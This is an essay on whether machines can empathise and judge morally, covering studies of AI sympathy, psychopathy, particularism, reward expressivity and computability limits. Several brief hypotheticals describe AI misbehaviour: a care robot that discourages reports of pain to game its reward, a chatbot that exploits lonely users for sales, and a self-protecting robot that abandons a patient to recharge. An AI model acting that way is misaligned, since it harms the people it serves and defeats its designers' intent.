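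Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They write about medicine, where patients often hint at a worry, for example by saying anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and say more only if the doctor responds to the hint. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment if they think the doctor is genuinely worried about them. On this account, a doctor empathises by attending to a particular patient and imagining what the illness is like for him, guided by her own emotional responses. But the argument is about attention and motivation, and Montemayor and colleagues say the doctor doesn't need any special inner experience while she empathises.

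1. To empathise with a patient is to attend to what matters to him, out of a wish to help him.
2. An AI system has no such wish and only applies general rules to data about him.
3. If it picks out what he needs, it does so by accident, so it does not empathise.

The weak point in this argument is the word "accident". It is no accident that a smoke alarm sounds when the kitchen is on fire, even though the alarm has no wish to save anyone. Montemayor and colleagues could correctly reply that a patient's needs are far more varied than an alarm's single task, but then the question is how reliably a machine responds to those needs. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the agents with full empathy passed food mostly when their partner was hungry, because their objective included its hunger.

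Montemayor and colleagues also claim that a machine can work out someone's feelings only by analogy, matching the person's expression to one of its own states. Yoshida and Man's agents worked this way. But a language model learns about emotion from text about other people, and it doesn't have to compare their feelings with states of its own.

This argument is therefore about functional states. Montemayor and colleagues say that it would apply even to a conscious computer if it lacked the right motives. They also allow that AI might reproduce compassion and sympathy, which they distinguish from empathy. Their definition of empathy is more demanding than the usual one in health care. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines it as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which a machine could plausibly do.

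They also object to imitation empathy on ethical grounds, because it could deceive people with dementia and the label "empathy" could help underfunded hospitals justify replacing staff. They would accept a program that gave competent patients feedback on their emotions, like a smart journal, as long as nobody called it empathy. This objection is about honesty and staffing, so it doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine.

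### What sympathy costs the giver

The psychologist Anat Perry (2023) gives another reason to value human empathy. Her argument in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* is roughly as follows.

1. Empathy costs people time and emotional effort, so they can't give it to everyone.
2. Receiving it therefore shows someone that they matter to the giver.
3. A chatbot's sympathy costs it nothing and is available to anyone.
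4. A chatbot's sympathy therefore can't show someone that they matter.

BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises nine later studies in which Perry and colleagues gave over 6,000 people AI-written replies, sometimes attributing them to a person. People found the same replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them. According to BFHU, the difference was especially large for replies that expressed shared feeling or concern, and some people would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from AI immediately.

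The burden on the helper can't be the whole explanation, because a warm person who finds it easy to comfort others is no less compassionate than someone who finds it a strain. Some people also prefer help that places no burden on the helper. Graves and Compson mention elderly patients in Japan who like robot care because they don't feel obliged to return the favour.

In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry more recently proposes that empathy leads people to expect future closeness and commitment. This fits the warm person, who will probably visit again next week. But a care robot that came every morning would also give people good reason to expect future help, even if not friendship.

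The argument is about what people can learn from a reply they receive. It would apply even to a machine that met all three standards, if its sympathy were still effortless. It therefore suggests that the right behaviour may do less good when it comes from a machine, but not that the machine lacks compassion.

### The benefit to the recipient

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) deliberately avoids the question of whether a machine's empathy is real. It argues that people benefit from feeling heard and cared for, and that a chatbot can make them feel this way whether or not it feels any empathy. It cites evidence that people tell virtual agents more than they tell other people, because they are less afraid of being judged, and that they feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

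Bloom, who co-wrote the paper, had criticised human empathy for favouring some people over others. ChatGPT did not seem to have this fault in the researchers' informal tests. It expressed no less sympathy for strangers or for particular social groups, and it showed no fatigue. In cases modelled on classic experiments, it cited fairness as a reason not to put the person it expressed sympathy for ahead of others. Many of Batson's participants had put Sheri Summers ahead of others in this way.

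Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users must know they are talking to a machine, since hiding this would be dishonest. But Perry's studies suggest that people get less from a reply once they know this, so the benefit depends partly on the source. It may still be considerable, since onlookers in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments preferred AI replies even when they were accurately labelled. The loss matters more in some jobs than in others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant with psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where patients tend to do better if they feel truly cared for.

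Inzlicht and colleagues also accept that an AI's tireless sympathy could make ordinary human sympathy seem grudging, that people might lose the habit of sympathising with others, and that companies could exploit users' attachment. Most importantly, they concede that unconditional sympathy could encourage someone to keep mistreating others. Empathy needs moral discernment to be constructive, and they don't claim that AI has it.

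This partly brings back the question they set aside. A chatbot that comforts a bully and a chatbot that notices his victims may use equally kind words, but they need different functional states. The benefit to the recipient is a good answer to anyone who thinks that comforting someone requires feeling something, but it doesn't show that a machine can do without the right functional state.

### Moral zombies

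In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that such a being could not be a moral agent, meaning one that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. She thinks the same reason rules out algorithms.

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that something hurts.
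2. Nobody can understand such a reason, or be moved by it, without knowing what pain and pleasure are like.
3. An algorithm has never felt anything.
4. An algorithm therefore can't be a moral agent.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that the woman's pain is its reason for moving. She accepts that people can sympathise with kinds of pain they haven't felt, as people who have never given birth can with a woman in labour. But she thinks a being with no feelings at all can have values only in the sense of a list with numbers attached.

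Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that every capacity needed for moral agency could exist without experience. Semler begins with beliefs and desires, saying that it doesn't feel like anything to believe that Switzerland is a country or to want a marker to write on a whiteboard. A moral agent also needs moral concepts. An agent without feeling wouldn't know what pain feels like, so it would lack part of that concept, but it could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. The agent must also be able to recognise such facts as reasons, weigh them against other reasons, explain them and apply them to new cases.

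On this view, the zombie could move its foot because the woman was in pain. It would know that her pain counted against keeping its foot there, and it would act differently if the facts changed, for example if it learned she was joking.

The main disagreement is over what it takes to want something. Semler treats a desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, so a functional state is enough. Véliz follows the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. The marker example doesn't settle this, because someone wants a marker only for the sake of something else, and that chain of wants might end in something she enjoys. Semler considers this and replies that even then the enjoyment may not be part of the desire. Neither account gives supporters of the other much reason to change their minds.

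Véliz has two further replies to the claim that behaving like a moral agent is enough. The first is that a programmer can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. A machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and no list of exceptions would cover every case. Proxies are a serious problem for both written rules and rewards, as the robot that discourages reports of pain shows. But Semler rightly says that the problem comes from how people program machines, and a machine with feelings could have it too.

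Véliz also replies that treating algorithms as agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it isn't evidence about whether an algorithm is a moral agent. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work, even though the employee is a moral agent.

She also says that people can't persuade an algorithm with reasons and can only reprogram it. That was more plausible in 2021 than it is now, because a chatbot will often change its advice when a user gives it a good reason, although it may also do so when a researcher relabels the options.

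Véliz and Semler agree that the right behaviour isn't enough for moral judgement. Semler thinks the right functional state would be enough, but Véliz thinks a being can't have that state without felt experience. Semler claims only that an agent without experience is possible, and doesn't say that any existing machine is one.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to weapons that choose their own targets. They doubt that any set of rules could reproduce moral judgement, and they would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

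1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right moral reasons.
2. A machine can't act for reasons, because it lacks the necessary beliefs and desires.
3. Even when a machine picks a legitimate target, it therefore doesn't do so for the right reasons, and nobody should leave the decision to it.

They compare the weapon with a racist soldier who obeys the laws of war but welcomes the chance to kill people of the enemy's race. Most people would object to sending him, even if he shot only lawful targets. But the soldier acts for a vicious reason, while the weapon, on their account, acts for no reason. A guided missile has no reasons either, and people judge whoever fired it. A soldier who is indifferent to the people he kills is a closer comparison, though it is less obvious that his indifference makes a lawful shot wrong.

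The claim that machines can't act for reasons might be about functional states. In that case, Semler's answer is that an agent acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. This is close to what Haas and colleagues call moral competence, so researchers can test for it. A machine can also have bad reasons in this sense, like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's imaginary car that has learned to like killing dogs.

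Alternatively, acting for a reason might require experience. Semler says that Purves and colleagues suggest moral judgement may need a felt quality, without explaining why a being that lacked it could not judge. Read this way, their argument depends on Véliz's and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

### People who judge but do not care

Psychopathy is the nearest thing to a human test of these arguments, because psychopaths can often read other people's feelings while caring little about them. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, Blair (1995) examined whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, as most young children do. Children say that hitting someone is wrong even if the teacher allows it, which makes the rule against hitting moral, but that talking in class is fine with the teacher's permission, which makes the rule against talking conventional.

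Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths hardly distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a breach of convention, but they tended to say that both kinds of act were wrong even if the teacher allowed them. He suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules. When they explained why an act was wrong, they also mentioned the victim's suffering less often than the other offenders did.

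Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl later removed prisoners' incentive to call everything wrong. In a 2012 study, they told more than 100 prisoners in advance that most people would consider half the listed acts wrong even if no rule forbade them. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at identifying those acts.

In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave trolley-style dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. The psychopaths' judgements were close to normal, and they too found personal harms, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, less acceptable than impersonal ones, such as throwing the switch. The title is a bold conclusion to draw from 14 people, and a 2012 study by Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety approved of personal harms more often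 than other prisoners did. Still, most of this evidence fits the earlier finding that psychopathic traits affect people's choices more than their judgements.

If that is right, judging and caring are separate capacities. But the philosopher Elisa Aaltola thinks moral agency requires affective empathy. Her evidence is that psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people, who are capable of moral agency, have the reverse. Semler replies that psychopaths may be bad moral agents who understand morality but don't want to follow it.

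Psychopaths' normal verdicts on trolley cases don't show that a being with no feelings could judge morally, because psychopaths do have feelings. A psychopath who has burned his hand knows what pain is like, so he could meet Véliz's condition for understanding someone else's pain. Blair's finding about explanations also gives some support to the suspicion that psychopaths learned their verdicts from other people, as a language model may have learned the usual answer to the switch case. The evidence does show that normal answers to trolley cases are poor evidence of concern, in people or in machines.

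Montemayor and colleagues warn that a machine with only cognitive empathy might be "psychopathic". The comparison is useful but leaves out goals. A psychopath is dangerous because he has goals of his own and doesn't mind who suffers for them. A machine that could read feelings but had no goals would have no reason to manipulate anyone. A chatbot rewarded for selling subscriptions to lonely people would be much closer to a psychopath.

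### A body with something at stake

Some researchers think engineers could supply the missing concern by building a machine that can be harmed. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose robots made of soft, sensor-filled materials that would have to keep themselves intact, as a living body does. On their view, feelings arise from a body's efforts to keep itself within safe limits. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Antisocial Robots*, add that such a machine should learn to connect harm to others with harm to itself.

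1. Nothing can matter to a being unless things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for living creatures because their bodies can suffer damage and die.
3. A machine with real concern for others would therefore need a vulnerable body of its own, and a way to connect their harm with its own.

*Why care resists coding* also links care with vulnerability, but requires the carer to be vulnerable as well as the patient. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, thinks a moral agent needs a body for a different reason, so that it can act in the world and learn from the consequences. That body could be spread over several places, and the agent wouldn't need human-like consciousness.

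Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, designed several years after Man's paper with Damasio, helps to test the argument. Every Possessor could go hungry, but those that counted only their own hunger hardly ever shared. A stake of one's own is therefore not enough to produce help, and it isn't necessary either. If the Possessor's own drive were removed from the equation, only the Partner's hunger would count, and the one-step calculation would favour passing the food whenever the Partner was hungry. Having needs of their own did help the agents to read a partner's expression, but this is an advantage in cognitive empathy, not in concern.

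Supporters of the argument from vulnerability could reply that they are interested in real concern, not just helpful behaviour. But a simulated stake may not be a real one. In the food-sharing task, energy is a number, and when an agent starves the program starts another episode. Similarly, nothing bad happens to a chess program when it loses its queen. The case of a soft robot is harder to dismiss because the damage would be physical, but a car can also be physically damaged without the damage mattering to it.

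Having a fragile body does not by itself make damage bad for a robot. If the robot only has to detect damage and work to avoid it, a functional state is sufficient, and a simulated body might do just as well. If the robot has to feel the damage, a fragile body doesn't guarantee concern, and the robot's designers still need to explain where the feeling comes from. Man and Damasio hope that the right kind of self-regulation would produce it. They may be right, but there is no agreed test for whether a robot feels anything.

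If the designers succeeded, they would also have made a machine that could suffer, and that had a reason to protect itself even when this harmed a patient, for instance by leaving him to go and recharge its battery. A hospital that only needs a robot to help reliably would do better with one designed to give weight to the patient's welfare directly.

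## Whether moral judgement can be captured by a learnable function

Some critics of machine morality deny that moral judgement is a function, meaning a fixed procedure that takes a description of a case and returns a verdict. Their objection does not depend on claims about feeling. Delphi, Noothigattu and colleagues' averaged voter, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's theorem prover are all functions of this kind.

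In mathematics, a function can be just an infinite list that pairs every possible case with a verdict. Anyone who thinks that moral questions have right answers, and that identical cases must get the same answer, already accepts that such a list exists. The dispute is over whether a machine could represent it in finite form, learn it from examples, pursue it as a reward, or compute its verdicts in time to act.

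### Features that change sides

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules captures what a good person knows. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, rather like perception. It can't be a simple habit of sparing people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right to something. He thinks that for any written code, however subtle, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong even to its author.

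McDowell supports this mostly by appealing to how things look "to an unprejudiced eye". Defenders of principles can reply by adding exceptions, such as replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Whether this reply works depends on whether the list of exceptions ever ends.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy offers a reason to think that moral judgements might not be captured by a learnable function. He is a particularist, meaning he denies that morality is best understood in terms of principles, though he believes moral questions have right answers. On his view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against an act in another.

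Suppose one patient on a ward tells a joke and another mocks a confused old man. If the other patients enjoy the joke, that makes telling it better. If they enjoy the mockery, that makes it worse. A system that gives each feature a fixed weight can't represent this, because enjoyment would add the same number to both scores, and no number is both positive and negative. But a designer can add a term for the combination:

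score = 2 · enjoyment − 3 · cruelty − 4 · (enjoyment × cruelty)

Each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weights are invented.

| | Nobody enjoys it | People enjoy it | Effect of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Mockery | −3 | −5 | −2 |

Dancy's point therefore rules out fixed weights, including those in Noothigattu and colleagues' system, but not functions in which features interact. Such functions can imitate McDowell's related idea of "silencing" just as easily. He thinks that a brave person facing danger for a good cause doesn't weigh the danger against the cause, because the danger stops counting as a reason to leave. A term that cancels the weight of danger in those circumstances would produce the same choice, even if McDowell would deny that it explained the choice.

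A particularist can answer that the reversals never end. If the old man asked for a comic roast on his birthday, people's enjoyment counts in favour again, unless he asked only because he was afraid of them. Nobody could write down a term for every such reversal, but nobody has to, because a neural network can learn interactions that no programmer has listed. People likewise learn the piano without a full set of rules. *Rules*, an essay on how people store moral knowledge, notes that it is extremely hard to state rules that would turn someone into a pianist or a chess master.

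McDowell argues that moral judgement can't be captured in a principle that someone could use as a premise in reasoning. A neural network's billions of weights are nothing like such a principle, but a computer can still run the network. A kind person also handles endless new situations with a finite brain, so being finite can't by itself prevent a network from doing the same.

### Jack, Jill and a neural network

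In 1999 Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles. *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (Guarini, 2006) tested this suggestion. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) reports that Guarini trained a small network on 22 cases and that it then did fairly well on 38 others. The training cases included "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved" (permissible) and "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money" (not permissible).

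Guarini trained a later version of the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. It processed each case one phrase at a time, keeping a running summary in 24 numbers, and learned to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Guarini then gave it "Jack kills Jill" without a motive or consequence, which it had not been given before, and it classified this as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

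Guarini concludes that in this network killing consistently counted against an act and escaping a burden consistently counted in its favour, though how strongly could vary. If so, the network had acquired something like principles without anyone writing them, which is a difficulty for Dancy's particularism. But the result depends on the training cases. A network trained on jokes and mockery would have to learn that the same feature can count for one act and against another, and networks of this kind can learn that.

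Changing a verdict for a reason was harder than reaching one. Guarini based some cases on another of Thomson's thought experiments, in which a woman wakes to find that music lovers have connected her to a famous violinist, who will die if she unplugs herself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape, and the comparison has led some opponents of abortion to change their minds. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a killing case that the network correctly classified as impermissible, although its internal representation of the case was closer to those of permissible cases than to those of impermissible ones.

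A person who noticed that resemblance could reason that she must either treat the cases alike or find a relevant difference. The network could do neither because it could not represent or offer a reason. Guarini proposes passing its internal representations to a separate system that reasons explicitly. A modern chatbot can state such a reason and revise its answer, though that reason may not have caused the change.

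Guarini also suggests a middle position between Dancy and his opponents. A moral standard may be true but have too many conditions for anyone to use it in reasoning. He calls such conditions unsurveyable. For example, planning a killing in advance makes a bank robber's crime worse, but planning may make killing in a just war less bad by keeping it under control. If there were ten thousand such conditions, a computer could apply the standard even though a person couldn't. The drawback is that nobody could check the computer's standard by reading it.

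### Two rules that fit the same examples

McDowell takes another argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". McDowell uses the example to attack the idea that an inner mechanism guarantees how someone will go on. The example also applies to any machine that learns from a finite set of verdicts.

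Suppose a program learns from two labelled cases, the switch case (permissible) and the footbridge case (wrong). It records whether the plan uses the victim as a means and whether the agent harms him by bodily force, and permits an act if its score is above zero:

score = 1 − *a* · means − *b* · force

| | Means | Force | Training label | Score if *a* = 2, *b* = 0 | Score if *a* = 0, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
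| Switch | 0 | 0 | Permissible | 1 | 1 |
| Footbridge | 1 | 1 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Loop | 1 | 0 | None | −1 | 1 |

Both rules fit the training cases perfectly, but one forbids diverting the trolley in the loop case and the other permits it. If the program splits the weight equally, so that *a* and *b* are both 1, the loop case scores zero. A million more switch and footbridge cases would not help, because the two features would still always occur together. A label for the loop case would decide between these two rules, but other rules would agree on all three cases and differ on a fourth.

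Wallach reports that Guarini's early network could become biased by sex if the training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. If only Jill killed permissibly in those cases, the rules "killing to save innocent people is permissible" and "killing by Jill is permissible" would fit them equally well. The network could learn the rule about Jill and still score highly on similar test cases. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) questions the impressive accuracy of models like Delphi for this sort of reason, and tests moral classifiers with contrast sets, which are altered versions of existing cases.

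Children also learn from a finite number of examples, yet nearly all of them write 1002 after 1000. Their biology or upbringing must make some continuations seem natural. Every learner therefore faces the problem, but it may be worse for a machine whose tendencies differ from ours. For example, language models changed their verdicts when Oh and Demberg relabelled the options, a change that few people would think relevant. Teachers can reduce the problem by giving reasons along with verdicts, and a program can reduce it by requesting verdicts on cases where its candidate rules give different results.

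### Fair turns and forgetful rewards

Reinforcement learning replaces labelled verdicts with rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that the standard type of reward, called a Markov reward, cannot express every goal a designer might have, though researchers often assume it can. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state, but not on earlier events.

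A small example shows the difficulty. A care robot has time for one extra visit in the morning and one in the afternoon, and its designer wants Ruth and Sam to get one visit each, in either order. The robot's state records only the time of day. The designer can therefore choose four numbers: *r*₁ and *s*₁ for visiting Ruth or Sam in the morning, and *r*₂ and *s*₂ for the afternoon.

| Plan | Total reward | Acceptable? |
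|---|---|---|
| Ruth, then Sam | *r*₁ + *s*₂ | Yes |
| Sam, then Ruth | *s*₁ + *r*₂ | Yes |
| Ruth twice | *r*₁ + *r*₂ | No |
| Sam twice | *s*₁ + *s*₂ | No |

The totals for the two fair plans add up to *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *s*₁ + *s*₂, and so do the totals for the two unfair ones. The designer therefore can't pick numbers that score both fair plans above both unfair ones. If each fair plan scored 10, the unfair plans would also average 10, so at least one of them would score 10 or more.

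Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example, in which an agent has two possible actions and must take a different one in each of two states. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. They prove that the problem arises whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies (complete plans for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the resulting sequences of events. When they sampled random tasks in small artificial environments, some kinds of task were nearly always inexpressible, so the problem isn't limited to contrived cases.

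The ward robot needs only a little memory. If its state also recorded which patient had the morning visit, the designer could give it a point for visiting the other one in the afternoon. Abel and colleagues mention more general remedies, including rewards that depend on history, "reward machines" that capture a task's structure, and temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always" and "until". Memory makes learning harder, because a robot with two options at each of 20 steps has over a million possible histories to learn about.

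Many moral requirements depend on the past, including promises, gratitude and taking turns, so this limitation is a serious concern for a robot rewarded only for a patient's current pain score. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Keeping a patient able to refuse treatment, even if he never does, looks like a modal task.

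Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for deciding whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a known environment, and for constructing the reward if it can. But even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which ward the robot will work on may therefore be unable to write its reward in advance.

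### A dilemma hidden in software

Some researchers have looked for a moral question that no program can answer correctly, however its makers specify or train it. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) lead up to one with variations on the trolley problem in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In one variation, a villainess is ready to send a trolley at some workmen, and the only way to stop her is to shoot her, but she is about to change her mind. In another, she is already pulling the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. Shooting her would do needless harm in both cases, but neither a person nor a robot could know that.

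In the last case, no information is missing. The villainess, who says she has reformed, is now an engineer delivering software to control the switch, and she hands over all the code. A robot guard must let her go and install the software if the software can never send a train at the workmen, and must detain her otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, but no program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver.

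The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had a checker that always answered correctly. They could use it to write a contrary program that takes any program's code and checks whether that program would stop if given its own code. If it would, the contrary program runs for ever; otherwise, it stops. Given its own code, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. That is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

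The engineer can hide any program inside the switch software. The software runs the hidden program for a number of steps that depends on the length of the signal it receives. If the hidden program has stopped by then, the software sends a train at the workmen; otherwise it does not. The software is therefore safe for signals of every length only if the hidden program never stops, so a guard that could judge all such software correctly could solve the halting problem. This is true even if the switch software always responds quickly.

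A human guard might do no better. Suppose the hidden program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. The software is safe only if no such number exists. That is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not settled in more than 250 years of work. Englert and colleagues make no claim about human guards, but anyone who thinks the limit doesn't apply to them has to explain how people could reliably answer questions that no program can.

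The robot's difficulty is also factual, not moral, since what it ought to do is clear if the software is safe. It would face the same difficulty inspecting a lift. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and a checker can still judge many programs correctly and leave the rest undecided. They recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a proof of safety that a computer can check. The guard could then refuse to install unproven software without locking up its author, which would remove the original dilemma.

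### More options than anyone can check

A computer may take too long to answer a question that it can answer in principle. If a robot has 20 patients to visit and the order affects how much each will suffer, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 77 years. Cleverer methods can avoid checking every order, but for many planning problems nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly.

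Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, finds that most of the problems he analyses in consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable, meaning that the work they require grows too fast to be practical as the problems get larger. Sources of difficulty include predicting consequences, handling uncertainty and anticipating what other agents will do. Following rules can also be hard, because an agent may have to work out whether a long plan breaks one. An earlier analysis, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that hedonism takes less computation than consequentialism or deontology, which it put in the same class of difficulty.

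These results depend on how the researchers turn a moral theory into a computing problem, and on requiring an exact answer. A nurse with 20 patients sees the sickest first and changes her plan when someone gets worse, without comparing every possible order. Few people would say she had failed morally because a slightly better order existed. If nobody could find the best order in time, her duty was presumably to find a good one, and a robot's duty could be the same.

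### Who faces each limit

The table sorts the results by whether they concern one method or any judge.

| Result | Who or what it limits | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Features change sides | Systems with fixed weights | Interactions between features |
| Markov rewards can't express some tasks | Agents whose reward ignores the past | Memory of relevant events |
| Examples fit many rules | Any learner | Reasons, and questions about disputed cases |
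| No program can check all software | Any program, and people too unless they can do what no program can | Requiring proof, or declining to act |
| Too many options to compare | Any judge with limited time | Accepting a good answer |

None of these results shows a limit that applies only to machines. The best remaining argument for one is a stronger reading of McDowell, who says people grasp right conduct "from the inside out", starting from what a virtuous person is like. A follower might argue that only those who share a moral outlook can tell how to judge a new case consistently with earlier ones, so a record of past verdicts can't settle the next. A machine trained once on such a record would then judge less well as new situations arose.

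But children don't share the outlook at first either. They acquire it by taking part in a way of life in which other people correct them, and nothing in the argument shows that correction can work only on humans. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues for building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work. On a ward, that could mean letting nurses keep correcting the robot, and explaining why, after it starts work.
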